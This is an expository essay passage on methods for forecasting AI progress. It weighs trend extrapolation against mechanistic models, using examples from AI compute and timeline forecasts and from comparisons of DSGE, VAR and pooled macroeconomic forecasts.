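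### Three forecasts of more of the same

Erdil supports his argument with three cases in which, he says, people wrongly extrapolated from the AI of their day. The first is the premise, in Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*, that computers need rules from a programmer. The premise is less rigid in context, because Frey and Osborne go on to argue that computers were already taking over tasks without explicit rules, such as reading handwriting, wherever enough data existed. The only bottlenecks they saw remaining were handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity and social intelligence.

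To turn the bottlenecks into a forecast, the two researchers and a group of machine-learning specialists labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They fitted a statistical classifier to nine job characteristics, such as finger dexterity and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. It put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. In tests on labels they had held back, the classifier scored almost 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score measured how well the classifier matched the group's judgements, not whether it predicted what later happened to the jobs.

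This was a mechanistic forecast, and later progress in AI cast doubt on part of it. A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk, but language models were now writing essays and code. They still thought that unstructured manual work, in-person relationships and radical creativity were hard to automate.

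The second case is the view of AI as a "prediction machine". From 2012 to 2019 the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. Erdil says people expected better versions of the same thing and got generative AI. *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) extends the view to tools that write and draw, and a language model does predict the next word. But the description fits almost any outcome, so nobody could have worked out from it in 2016 that next-word prediction would produce working software.

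The third is the 2016 list of what AI could do, from *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* by Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu. Ng (2016) offered a rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. He also allowed for a breakthrough, though he saw no clear path to one. A reader who treated his list as a ten-year forecast would have gone badly wrong, but Ng was mostly describing the present, as his title makes clear.

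None of these people extended a measured series, so the cases are not evidence against extending a benchmark score. They are a reason not to assume that future AI will do the same kinds of things as present AI, an assumption Erdil also criticizes in Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on output. But because Erdil doesn't count the failures of first-principles forecasts, the cases can't show which method fails more often.

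### When an input runs out

Knowing the causes of AI progress can also help forecasters who already have a good trend. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) names data, computation, expertise and energy as the main inputs to AI. A trend in AI performance depends on inputs like these and the money to pay for them, and there are limits to how fast each can keep growing.

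Suppose that each year spending on the largest training run grows 2.5-fold, newer chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and researchers make algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year (2.5 × 1.4 × 3). Suppose also that the largest run costs $1 billion today and that nobody can raise more than $100 billion for one. Spending reaches that ceiling in five years. After that, only the chips and the algorithms improve, and growth in effective compute drops to 4.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic chart, the line for effective compute becomes about 40 per cent less steep.

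A forecaster can't anticipate this bend from the past series alone, but she can if she knows roughly where the ceiling is. If the ceiling is $30 billion, the bend comes after 3.7 years, and if it is $1 trillion, after 7.5, so a 33-fold difference in the ceiling moves the date by less than four years. A shortage of chips, electricity or skilled researchers would work in the same way.

The hard part of modelling the mechanism is listing all the inputs, because a limit on one input slows the trend only if developers can't find a substitute. In their retrospective, Frey and Osborne suggested that language models of the current kind might already be close to their upper limit. Training data could not obviously grow by further orders of magnitude, many people expected Moore's law to run out by about 2025, and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train while business models remained unproven.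 These concerns were sensible, but scores kept rising on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. One input they had not listed was test-time compute, the computation that a model uses to work on a question before it answers, which Erdil credits with a large gain in mathematics.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Whitfill and colleagues built a model that can at least estimate how AI progress would change if governments halved the supply of advanced chips, which a trend line can't do. For anyone choosing a policy, this may matter more than a small gain in average accuracy.

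The Lucas critique also applies to that model. Its equation for algorithmic progress has fixed coefficients, which describe how researchers used computation while it was growing fast. If computation became scarce, researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that use less of it, and the coefficients might change, just as the slope of the Phillips curve did. Modelling the researchers' choices as well would address this, but it would add more quantities to estimate.

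Economists faced the same difficulty. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes a way to simulate policies in existing models while letting people's expectations adjust. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that other economists had found Lucas's strategy vulnerable to the logic of his critique. Governments have reasons for changing their rules, and people who understand those reasons may anticipate a change. Grossman therefore proposes modelling the policymakers' choices too.

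### Plausible stories and guessed inputs

The main objection to modelling the mechanism is that a plausible story is not evidence of accuracy. Frey and Osborne drew their bottlenecks from the technical literature and a workshop of engineers, and were still wrong about programming. Erdil's calculation depends on how much computation it will take to discover an unknown algorithm, a quantity nobody has ever observed, so the result is a guess however precise the arithmetic. A forecaster who has worked through the steps may also trust the result more than she should.

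When there is no data series, everyone has to guess. A person who feels sure that AI won't do some job for 50 years is also guessing how hard the job is, without writing the guess down. Erdil has written his down, so anyone can change the weights and see the result move from 20 per cent to 4 or 36. That makes the model easier to criticise, but not more accurate.

A stronger reply is that a forecaster can check the parts of a mechanism before the outcome arrives. Well before 2030, forecasters will be able to measure whether total computation is on course to grow 1,000-fold. Erdil also expects AI to catch up with people sooner in science than in physical work, because evolution had a very long time to refine perception and movement but very little to refine scientific reasoning. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would be harder to automate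 with language models. Evidence could contradict one of these expectations before AI reaches human level.

A model of the mechanism can also identify the right conditions but misjudge when they will be met. In 2013, *The Future of Employment* listed two requirements for a computer to make a subtle joke: a store of knowledge comparable to a person's and a way to measure the joke's subtlety. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne observed that "we now have both". They had misjudged how soon this would happen. Their 2013 paper quoted figures for the falling cost of computing and the growth of internet traffic, but they didn't use those trends to estimate a date.

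## The case for combining trends with mechanisms

A forecaster who knows some of the causes of a trend can extrapolate the trend to estimate a date, then use what she knows to adjust the estimate. The trend reflects the effects of causes that nobody has identified, and the adjustment accounts for changes that have not yet affected the data.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, began with METR's measurements of time horizons on coding tasks. Its forecasters think that extending measured trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. They also think benchmark results are now better evidence than comparisons with the human brain. But they don't expect the line to stay straight:

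- Limits on chips, investment, electricity and recruitment may slow the growth of inputs, which would bend the trend down.
- AI systems may do more of the research that improves AI, which would bend it up.
- Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, which would also bend it up.

They expect doublings to get easier because a system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Anyone who expects such a system must therefore expect the doublings to speed up at some point, or the trend to jump.

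Suppose the time horizon now doubles every four months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will be about a thousand times longer, which takes ten doublings.

| Assumption | Months until ten doublings |
|---|---|
| The trend continues | 40 |
| Slower growth of inputs makes each doubling after the fifth take 50% longer | 50 |
| Help from AI makes progress 25% faster after the fifth doubling | 36 |
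| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 26 |
| All three corrections | 28 |

The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last makes the most difference here, and small changes to it matter. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time instead of 10 per cent less, the 26 months become 32. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. It is also unsure what time horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In 2026 it therefore added two other starting points, the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers.

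A correction can also count the same cause twice. If AI tools already help researchers, the recent trend includes that help, and a forecaster who adds the whole effect on top of it will overestimate the rate of progress. The AI Futures Project found a version of this mistake in its own model, which had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. The group changed that assumption because AI was starting to make a noticeable difference.

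### Splitting a trend into factors

To correct for one input, a forecaster has to know how much of the trend comes from it. In the earlier example, spending on the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The growth rates of multiplied factors add up in logarithms, so in orders of magnitude a year effective compute grew by

0.398 + 0.146 + 0.477 = 1.021

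If spending stops growing, she removes 0.398 and keeps the rest.

The errors add up too. Suppose her estimate of each growth rate has a typical error of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the errors are independent, some will be too high when others are too low, and they partly cancel:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17

If the errors are fully shared, all three estimates are off in the same direction and the combined error is 0.3. If they are partly shared, with correlation ρ between each pair, the combined error is 0.1 × √(3 + 6ρ), which is 0.24 when ρ is 0.5.

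A forecaster who applies the same wrong growth rates for ten years ends up with ten times the one-year error, measured in orders of magnitude. The forecast is off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) if the errors in the rates are independent, and by 3 (a factor of 1,000) if they are fully shared.

Errors in forecasts of different AI inputs are likely to be somewhat correlated, because most of the inputs depend on money. If investors lose interest, companies buy fewer chips, hire fewer researchers and run fewer experiments. A forecaster who is too optimistic about computation will therefore probably be too optimistic about algorithms as well.

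Splitting the forecast helps only if it is more accurate than estimating growth in effective compute directly. If the forecaster has a good record of effective compute and can estimate its growth to within 0.1, adding up three separate estimates makes her forecast worse, even when their errors are independent. If her best direct estimate has an error of 0.3, splitting nearly halves the error when the three errors are independent but does not reduce it when they are fully shared.

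Forecasters often measure total growth and one factor's contribution, then attribute the remainder to the other factor. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.02 orders of magnitude a year, and a forecaster attributes 0.54 to computation and the remaining 0.48 to algorithms. If computation really contributes 0.44, she has underestimated algorithms by 0.10, but her forecast of the total will stay accurate as long as both factors keep growing at the same rates. If growth in computation stops, she will predict total growth of 0.48 when the correct figure is 0.58, even though her split matched past growth exactly.

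### Whether people estimate better in parts

Forecasters often have to guess the factors, so it matters whether people guess better when a question is split into parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups, one answering each question directly and the other answering it in parts. Splitting the questions made people more accurate, especially on questions they knew little about.

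MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit of splitting a problem into parts depends on the problem. In their reanalysis of 15 problems from two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy on the nine whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on the other six. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made the other estimates worse.

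The way errors combine may explain this. If a direct guess at a huge, unfamiliar number is typically off by a factor of 100, but people can guess each of its three parts to within a factor of 3, multiplying those guesses gives an estimate that is typically off by a factor of about 7, assuming the errors are independent. But if people can already guess the total to within a factor of 2, and guess the parts no more accurately, splitting it raises the typical error to a factor of more than 3.

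By this standard, splitting should help with a quantity such as the total computation used for AI research. It should help less with next year's score on the imaginary benchmark, which past scores already confine to a narrow range. These experiments mostly tested estimates of existing quantities, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. They also don't contradict the finding that Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after imagining how an event might come about, because those experts were elaborating stories and didn't have to multiply estimates together.

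### Theory that the data can override

Economists have a formal way to combine a mechanism with the historical record. In a DSGE-VAR, they use a theoretical model of the economy (the DSGE) to set the prior for a statistical model (the VAR). They then estimate the VAR as if they had a mixture of real data and artificial data from the DSGE model. In practice, they use the averages and correlations that the DSGE model implies, because simulated data would add random noise.

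A number called λ sets the ratio of artificial to real observations. Suppose theory implies that 0.9 of this quarter's value carries over to the next, while the real data alone suggest 0.5. If past values vary equally in both sets of data, the combined estimate is

φ = (λ × 0.9 + 0.5)/(λ + 1)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. It approaches 0.9 as λ grows and 0.5 as λ shrinks towards zero. The forecaster can choose λ by comparing the marginal likelihoods of models with different values of λ. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all the coefficient values allowed by its prior.

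Martínez-Martín, Morris and colleagues tried this for Spain in *Merging structural and reduced-form models for forecasting* (2019). They estimated their models on moving windows of 95 quarters and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead over 2005–2018, a period that included the financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The value of λ that best fit the data was 0.75 in every window but one, which gives theory a weight of about 43 per cent. Estimated trend growth was 0.23 per cent a quarter in the DSGE model alone and 0.36 in the DSGE-VAR, which was closer to the actual average of about 0.40.

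The forecasts improved less clearly than the growth estimate. For GDP one quarter ahead, the DSGE-VAR was more accurate than the DSGE model but less accurate than both a BVAR and a simple autoregression. At longer horizons, none of the differences for GDP was statistically significant. For inflation, the DSGE-VAR beat the BVAR at two, four, six and eight quarters ahead, though three of those four results only just reached the 5 per cent significance threshold. Its advantage over an ordinary VAR for inflation was never significant.

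Martínez-Martín and colleagues also added the theory-based DSGE model's estimates of unexpected changes in labour supply to the VAR and the BVAR as another data series. This brought no relevant gain in accuracy. In Spain, then, theory was more useful for restraining coefficients than for supplying extra data.

### Averaging several mechanisms

A forecaster who doubts every available mechanism can average the forecasts those mechanisms produce, which economists call pooling. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 1 and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 0.95. Including a much less accurate forecast can make the average worse than the best single forecast. If the second forecast has a typical error of 2, the average has a typical error of 1.12 even when the errors are independent,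 compared with 1 for the first forecast alone.

In *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models*, Wolters (2013) pooled four DSGE models of the American economy. He made 123 sets of forecasts for 1984–2000, using only the data available at each date, and measured their errors relative to those of the Federal Reserve's staff. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models*, Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2022) pooled six models with five weighting methods and forecast the years up to 2018. They measured errors relative to those of one of the six, a standard model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters. The table shows a simple average for the American pool and the best of the methods tried for the euro-area pool.

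| Forecast | Best single model | Pool | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 1.24 | 1.11 | −10% |
| US output growth, 3 quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.89 | +3% |
| US interest rate, 1 quarter ahead | 1.75 | 1.42 | −19% |
| Euro area, three variables jointly, 1 quarter ahead | 0.889 | 0.926 | +4% |
| Euro-area inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 0.775 | 0.831 | +7% |
| Euro-area interest rate, 4 quarters ahead | 0.940 | 0.667 | −29% |

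The American results are stronger evidence for pooling than they look, because nobody could have known in advance which single model would be best, and a forecaster who used the simple average didn't need to choose one. For inflation four quarters ahead, a different model was most accurate in each of three sub-periods. The most accurate model in 1995–2000 was the least accurate of the four over the whole period.

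This explanation doesn't apply to the euro-area results, since the table picks the best pool with hindsight too. A simple average would have done worse still, with a joint error of 1.061 one quarter ahead, probably because two of the six models had joint errors about 20 to 25 per cent above that of the Smets–Wouters model. Wolters, by contrast, found that a simple average did better than weights he estimated by regression, with relative errors of 1.11 and 1.30 for inflation four quarters ahead. The regression weights did worse partly because the method sometimes put all the weight on one model.

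Čapek and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they scored the whole range of probabilities. On the joint forecast four quarters ahead, the best pool's average logarithmic score was 0.67 higher than the Smets–Wouters model's, while the best single model's was 0.42 higher. Pooling can therefore make a forecast's uncertainty more realistic even when its central estimate is no more accurate. But both studies averaged mechanistic models with one another, so they support hedging between theories. Only the DSGE-VAR tests combining theory with statistical patterns in past data.

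### Whether the corrections add anything

Critics of corrected trends can point out that each correction adds at least one free parameter, which forecasters may set to match what they already believe. In the example of ten doublings, a forecaster who expects powerful AI soon can emphasize easier doublings and get 26 months, while one who expects it later can emphasize scarce inputs and get 50 months.

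Economists can use data to decide how much weight to give theory, but AI forecasters have little data on how progress responds when AI does much of the research, so they have to estimate that effect largely by judgement. The AI Futures Project reports that its three starting points (time horizons, revenue and the speed-up for programmers) led to similar dates for the automation of coding, which it finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so all three may share the same errors. The group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. One of them did see the results of a simplified model before he set some of his.

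Forecasters also use intuition after the model has run. One of the group's forecasters thought the model's 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60 per cent.

As with Erdil's calculation, the best reply is that other people can inspect the written assumptions and change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, tried replacing the accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady exponential. With his other parameters unchanged, this delayed his model's date for automated coding by five years. A critic who thinks the acceleration is speculative can see from this how much of the forecast depends on it. The group also publishes reasons for its revisions. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the model, explains why Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

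A forecaster can test whether the corrections also improve accuracy by publishing the uncorrected trend beside the corrected one and scoring both. Comparing a detailed model with a simpler one can also show whether the extra detail affects the forecast. The AI Futures Project has a version of its model with only three parameters, which extrapolates the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers, and its dates are similar to the full model's. The full model's extra parameters therefore seem to have little effect on the central date, but they are more useful for conditional forecasts.

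## Do microfounded economic models forecast better?

Economists have been comparing forecasts from detailed and simple models for more than fifty years, a much longer record than AI forecasters have. On average, microfounded models have been about as accurate as small statistical ones, more accurate for some variables and horizons and less accurate for others.

### Early defeats for structural models

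The big forecasting models that Lucas criticised were structural. Their builders wrote equations for consumption, investment, prices and so on, guided by theories of what drives each. In 1972 Charles Nelson found that one of these models, the FRB-MIT-Penn model of the American economy, forecast worse than simple equations that predicted each series from its own past. Wickens writes in *How Useful are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?* that economists have since widely accepted that pure time-series models often beat structural ones.

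In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested theories that explained the value of the dollar by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and inflation. They made the test easier than real forecasting by using the actual values of those inputs, which a forecaster would have had to predict. Even so, at horizons of up to a year, the theories did no better than a random walk. Errors in predicting the inputs can't explain that failure, so the fault lay in the equations or in the estimates of their coefficients.

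Structural models have sometimes forecast better than simple statistical ones. Rochelle Edge, Michael Kiley and Jean-Philippe Laforte compared the Federal Reserve's large structural model, FRB/US, with an autoregression over 1996–2002. In the figures that Wickens reproduces, FRB/US had 16 per cent more error than the autoregression for growth four quarters ahead, but 8 per cent less for inflation. The Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts, which add judgement to the models, had 19 per cent more error for growth and 30 per cent less for inflation.

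### The Smets–Wouters model

In 2007 Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published the DSGE model of the American economy that most later comparisons use. They fitted it to seven data series (output, consumption, investment, real wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate) and included seven kinds of shock. In the model, firms and workers can't adjust prices and wages freely, households get used to their past level of spending, and changing investment quickly is costly. The central bank sets interest rates by a rule.

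Each assumption becomes an equation. With the coefficients that McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, estimated from American data, the equation for consumption is roughly

cₜ = 0.42cₜ₋₁ + 0.58E(cₜ₊₁) − 0.11(rₜ − E(πₜ₊₁)) + other terms

Here c is consumption relative to its trend, r is the interest rate, π is inflation, and E marks what people expect. The other terms cover hours worked and shocks. Households spend more if they spent a lot last quarter or expect to spend a lot next quarter, and less if the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation.

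A VAR would fit every coefficient to the data without restriction. In the DSGE model, the first two coefficients must add up to one, and a single parameter, the strength of habit, largely determines both and also affects the third. Such restrictions reduce the number of parameters to estimate. McDonald and Shalizi estimate 36, whereas an ordinary two-lag VAR in the same seven series has 105 coefficients.

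Smets and Wouters reported that their DSGE model forecast better than VARs, including a Bayesian one, over 1990–2004. In *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*, Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015) converted some of the results into error ratios. For inflation, the DSGE model's error was 0.54 times that of a one-lag VAR four quarters ahead and 0.32 times eight quarters ahead. After results like these, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed making the DSGE model the benchmark for other forecasts to beat.

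### The comparison in real time

The proposal prompted Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) to run a more demanding test in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* They forecast American output growth, inflation and interest rates one to eight quarters ahead over 1992–2007. For each forecast, they used only the figures available at the time and estimated the models on the latest 20 years of data. They stopped before the financial crisis because they thought nobody could expect a model without housing or banks to forecast it.

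The other models included an autoregression for each series, a VAR of the three series being forecast, a random walk, and a BVAR of all seven series in the DSGE model. The table gives each model's RMSFE divided by the DSGE model's, so a number below 1 means the other model was more accurate.

| Forecast | Quarters ahead | Autoregression | Three-variable VAR | Random walk | Seven-variable BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
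| Output growth | 1 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Output growth | 4 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Output growth | 8 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 2.66 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| Inflation | 8 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 8.99 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 2.68 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.72 |

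For output growth, the autoregression was more accurate one quarter ahead and the DSGE model was more accurate at most of the longer horizons, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For inflation, the DSGE model was slightly more accurate one quarter ahead, but the autoregression was more accurate at all seven longer horizons, and significantly so at five of them.

But the inflation result depends on how much past data the models are estimated on. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all the data up to each date, instead of the latest 20 years, the autoregression was less accurate than the DSGE model at every horizon. Eight quarters ahead, the autoregression's error rose from about 0.27 to 0.40 percentage points, while the DSGE model's fell from 0.31 to 0.26. They call the two sets of results qualitatively similar, which is fair for output but not for inflation. A likely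 cause is the high inflation of the 1970s, which drops out of a 20-year window but stays in the full record and pulls a simple autoregression's forecasts upwards.

The models' relative accuracy also changed within the period. In the 1990s the autoregression beat the DSGE model at forecasting output over short horizons, but this advantage had disappeared by the mid-2000s. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts worsened relative to those of the simpler models. Gürkaynak and colleagues suspect that some of its earlier success came from hindsight, because Smets and Wouters had designed the model to fit data up to about 2004. A fully fair test could start only when they published it in 2007, shortly before the crisis.

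### Why the large BVAR was easy to beat

The seven-variable BVAR that Smets and Wouters compared with their DSGE model was a weak benchmark, though a sensible choice because it used the same data and a similar estimation method. In forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead, the DSGE model had 44 per cent less error than the BVAR, but the plain autoregression had 17 per cent less error than the DSGE model.

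Twenty years of quarterly data give only 80 observations of each series, too few to estimate 105 coefficients well, and the BVAR's random-walk prior did little to help. For output growth, the prior amounts to assuming that an economy that grew 1.5 per cent this quarter will grow 1.5 per cent every quarter after that. Growth soon returns towards its average, so the prior pulled the forecasts too far towards the latest quarter's rate.

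Gürkaynak and colleagues say that a smaller BVAR, or one with a different prior, might have done better, so this result doesn't count against BVARs in general. Wickens reports a comparison by New Zealand's central bank over 1998–2003 in which a BVAR was generally the most accurate method, ahead of both the bank's official forecasts and its DSGE model. The DSGE model was considerably worse than the BVAR for growth and inflation, but better for the exchange rate at longer horizons.

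### Matching the Federal Reserve's staff

Edge, Kiley and Laforte also tested a DSGE model that the Federal Reserve had built for its own use. Gürkaynak and colleagues describe its forecasts as competitive with the Fed staff's. Wickens reports that the model forecast growth slightly more accurately than an autoregression did. The autoregression was better for inflation at every horizon except two years, and the DSGE model's interest rate forecasts were the worst of any model's at most horizons. Wolters's comparison of DSGE models with the staff, discussed earlier under pooling, was similarly mixed.

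Forecasting as well as a central bank's staff is less impressive when all the forecasts are poor. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers*, Edge and Gürkaynak found that a DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly, and that statistical and judgemental forecasts were just as poor. McDonald and Shalizi cite this study as evidence that DSGE models forecast badly. They also say that VARs do much better, which Edge and Gürkaynak did not find.

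Their explanation is the Great Moderation, the calm period from the mid-1980s to 2007, when most of the movement in growth and inflation was unpredictable. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and 90 per cent of its variance is noise. Always forecasting the average gives a typical error of 0.50 points, and a perfect model gives 0.47. It is then almost impossible to tell good models from bad ones by their errors.

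Good policy can also make inflation hard to forecast. In one version of a small model that Wickens works through, the central bank offsets every foreseeable influence that would move inflation away from its target, so the best forecast is the target itself, and the rest of the model doesn't improve it.

Gürkaynak and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the errors of both the DSGE model and competing methods could be predicted from each method's own forecasts. A forecaster could in principle improve accuracy by correcting for these errors, though the pattern might change before she had enough data to learn it.

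### Whether a contest would notice a true model

Even if the Smets–Wouters model were exactly right, a forecasting contest might not show it. Minford and colleagues tested this by simulation, treating the model as the truth and generating 1,000 artificial histories of 200 quarters each. They then made false versions of the model by alternately raising and lowering its parameters by a fixed percentage, and compared these versions' forecasts of the last 67 quarters of each history with those of a one-lag VAR.

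The table shows how often each test rejected the false versions, based on growth, inflation and interest rates together. The tests are set to reject the true model 5 per cent of the time. Indirect inference, in the last column, tests fit to past data by simulating the economic model many times and checking whether a VAR estimated on the simulated data looks like one estimated on the actual data.

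| Error in the parameters | Forecasts 4 quarters ahead | Forecasts 8 quarters ahead | Indirect inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| 7% | 23% | 7% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Minford and colleagues think false models survive because of how economists treat leftover errors. A model with wrong parameters leaves larger errors when fitted to past data. Economists estimate how those errors persist from quarter to quarter and project them forward as part of the forecast. This correction partly makes up for the mistakes in the theory, so the false model begins to behave like a VAR.

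A wrong model can still be useful for forecasting. With 7 per cent errors in its parameters, the DSGE model was as accurate as the VAR when forecasting four quarters ahead. At eight quarters, the errors could reach 15 per cent before the DSGE model lost its advantage.

Short forecast comparisons can also miss a real advantage from mechanism. Even a DSGE model with exactly the right parameters would beat the VAR by a statistically significant margin only 17 per cent of the time when forecasting four quarters ahead. Gürkaynak and colleagues found no significant difference between the DSGE model and the autoregression for output, but we should expect that result from a comparison this short even if one method was somewhat better.

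These percentages come from a favorable setting, because every false model had the right equations and only the parameter values were wrong. Critics of DSGE models mostly think the equations themselves are wrong. In a summary of the work, Minford accepts that a different starting model might give different results. He also recommends testing models by indirect inference, and says a model that passes will forecast at least as well as a time-series model. He and Wickens were on the team that applied this test to the Smets–Wouters model, which failed.

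### Wickens's case against judging models by their forecasts

Wickens concludes from his review that DSGE forecasts are about as accurate as time-series or official ones. He thinks this is because of the models' mathematics, and that economists should stop using forecasts to test the models.

A DSGE model takes some variables as exogenous, meaning that they affect the economy but the theory doesn't explain them. Technology is one example, and foreign demand may be another. What people in the model do today depends on the values they expect these variables to take. To forecast anything, the economist must forecast the exogenous variables first, and since she has no theory of them, she usually extrapolates.

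Suppose a correct theory states that y equals the sum of all expected future values of z, starting with today's, with each quarter ahead discounted by a further 10 per cent. If z is exogenous and a share ρ of it carries over each quarter, then

y = z + 0.9ρz + (0.9ρ)²z + … = z/(1 − 0.9ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, y is 3.6 times z. An economist who has the right theory but estimates ρ at 0.9 will put y at 5.3 times z, which is 47 per cent too high. Wickens objects that, in a forecasting test, this error would count against the theory.

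The equation also shows why DSGE and VAR forecasts are so similar. Once the economist extrapolates z, all the expectations about the future disappear, and y depends only on things she can already observe. Wickens shows that the same happens in a full DSGE model, which reduces to the restricted statistical model that Giacomini described. Wickens expects this model to beat an ordinary VAR only if its restrictions are valid. The similar accuracy of the two suggests to him that the restrictions add little but don't badly contradict the data.

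This is a better defence of the theory than of the forecasts. Someone who needs to know next year's inflation also has to forecast the exogenous variables, and a model that leaves this hardest part to extrapolation doesn't help. Meese and Rogoff also showed that an economist can sometimes separate errors in the model from errors in its inputs by supplying the true inputs. That is difficult with the Smets–Wouters model because nobody observes its shocks directly.

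Wickens would rather test models on the data used to build them, although Peach and Webb's meaningless models also fitted past data well.

### Simulated centuries and swapped labels

The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi examined the claim, made in defence of DSGE models, that they describe the structure of the economy even if they forecast badly. They ran two checks on the Smets–Wouters model that they believed nobody had tried.

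They first generated artificial data from the model, then estimated it on 25 to 275 years of those data and forecast the next 250 years, repeating this 100 times. Forecasts improved until the model had about 100 years of data, then stopped improving. Many parameter estimates never came close to the true values. Estimates of the parameter that governs how much people work when wages change were about 93 per cent too low.

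McDonald and Shalizi call the forecasts dismal even with centuries of data. But the error levelled off only slightly above what the true parameters would have given, so most of the remaining error was randomness that no model could have predicted. The results do cast doubt on the parameter estimates, which economists use to predict the effects of new policies, because quite different values can produce almost the same forecasts, as Minford and colleagues also found.

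For the other check, McDonald and Shalizi gave the model real American data under the wrong labels. Hours worked might be labelled as inflation, for example, and investment as hours worked. The seven series can be mislabelled in 5,039 ways. For each arrangement, they estimated the model on 200 quarters and forecast the next 51, which ended in 2018. Depending on how they averaged the errors across series, 38 or 51 per cent of the wrong arrangements forecast better than the right one. When they scored the forecasts by the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes, 8 per cent did.

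The arrangement of labels with the best probability score put inflation in the place of consumption and output in the place of inflation. The equation for household spending then made inflation depend on past inflation, expected inflation and the gap between the interest rate and expected output growth, which makes no economic sense. Many parameters that are supposed to describe people's tastes or firms' technology barely changed when the labels were rearranged, which suggests that the data had little influence on them.

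The forecasting result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because all the arrangements were tested on the same 51 quarters, which included the recession of 2009. The correctly labelled model predicted a much stronger recovery than actually occurred. Its average squared error for output was 2.32, compared with 0.39 for one of the best wrong arrangements, but for inflation both had an error of 0.06. A nonsensical arrangement that happened to predict slow growth would have forecast output more accurately without describing anything real about the economy.

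On the data used for estimation, the correct labels scored better than all 5,039 wrong arrangements when the score counted both the fit and the priors. This gives some support to Wickens's case for testing models on past data. But economists had chosen those priors with the correct labels in mind, and 19 per cent of the wrong arrangements came within 10 per cent of the correct one's score.

### Adding the rest of the world

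The comparisons so far are between a theory-based model and a statistical one, so they don't separate the effect of mechanism from the effect of detail. Kolasa and Rubaszek, in *Does foreign sector help forecast domestic variables in DSGE models?*, compared DSGE models with one another. The simple model uses three data series and assumes a country has no foreign trade. The most detailed one uses nine and adds imports, exchange rates and foreign economies. They estimated both models for Britain, Canada and Australia and made forecasts for 1995–2013. The table shows the most detailed model's forecast error four quarters ahead, divided by the simple model's.

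| Forecast | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.14 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Prices | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Interest rate | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

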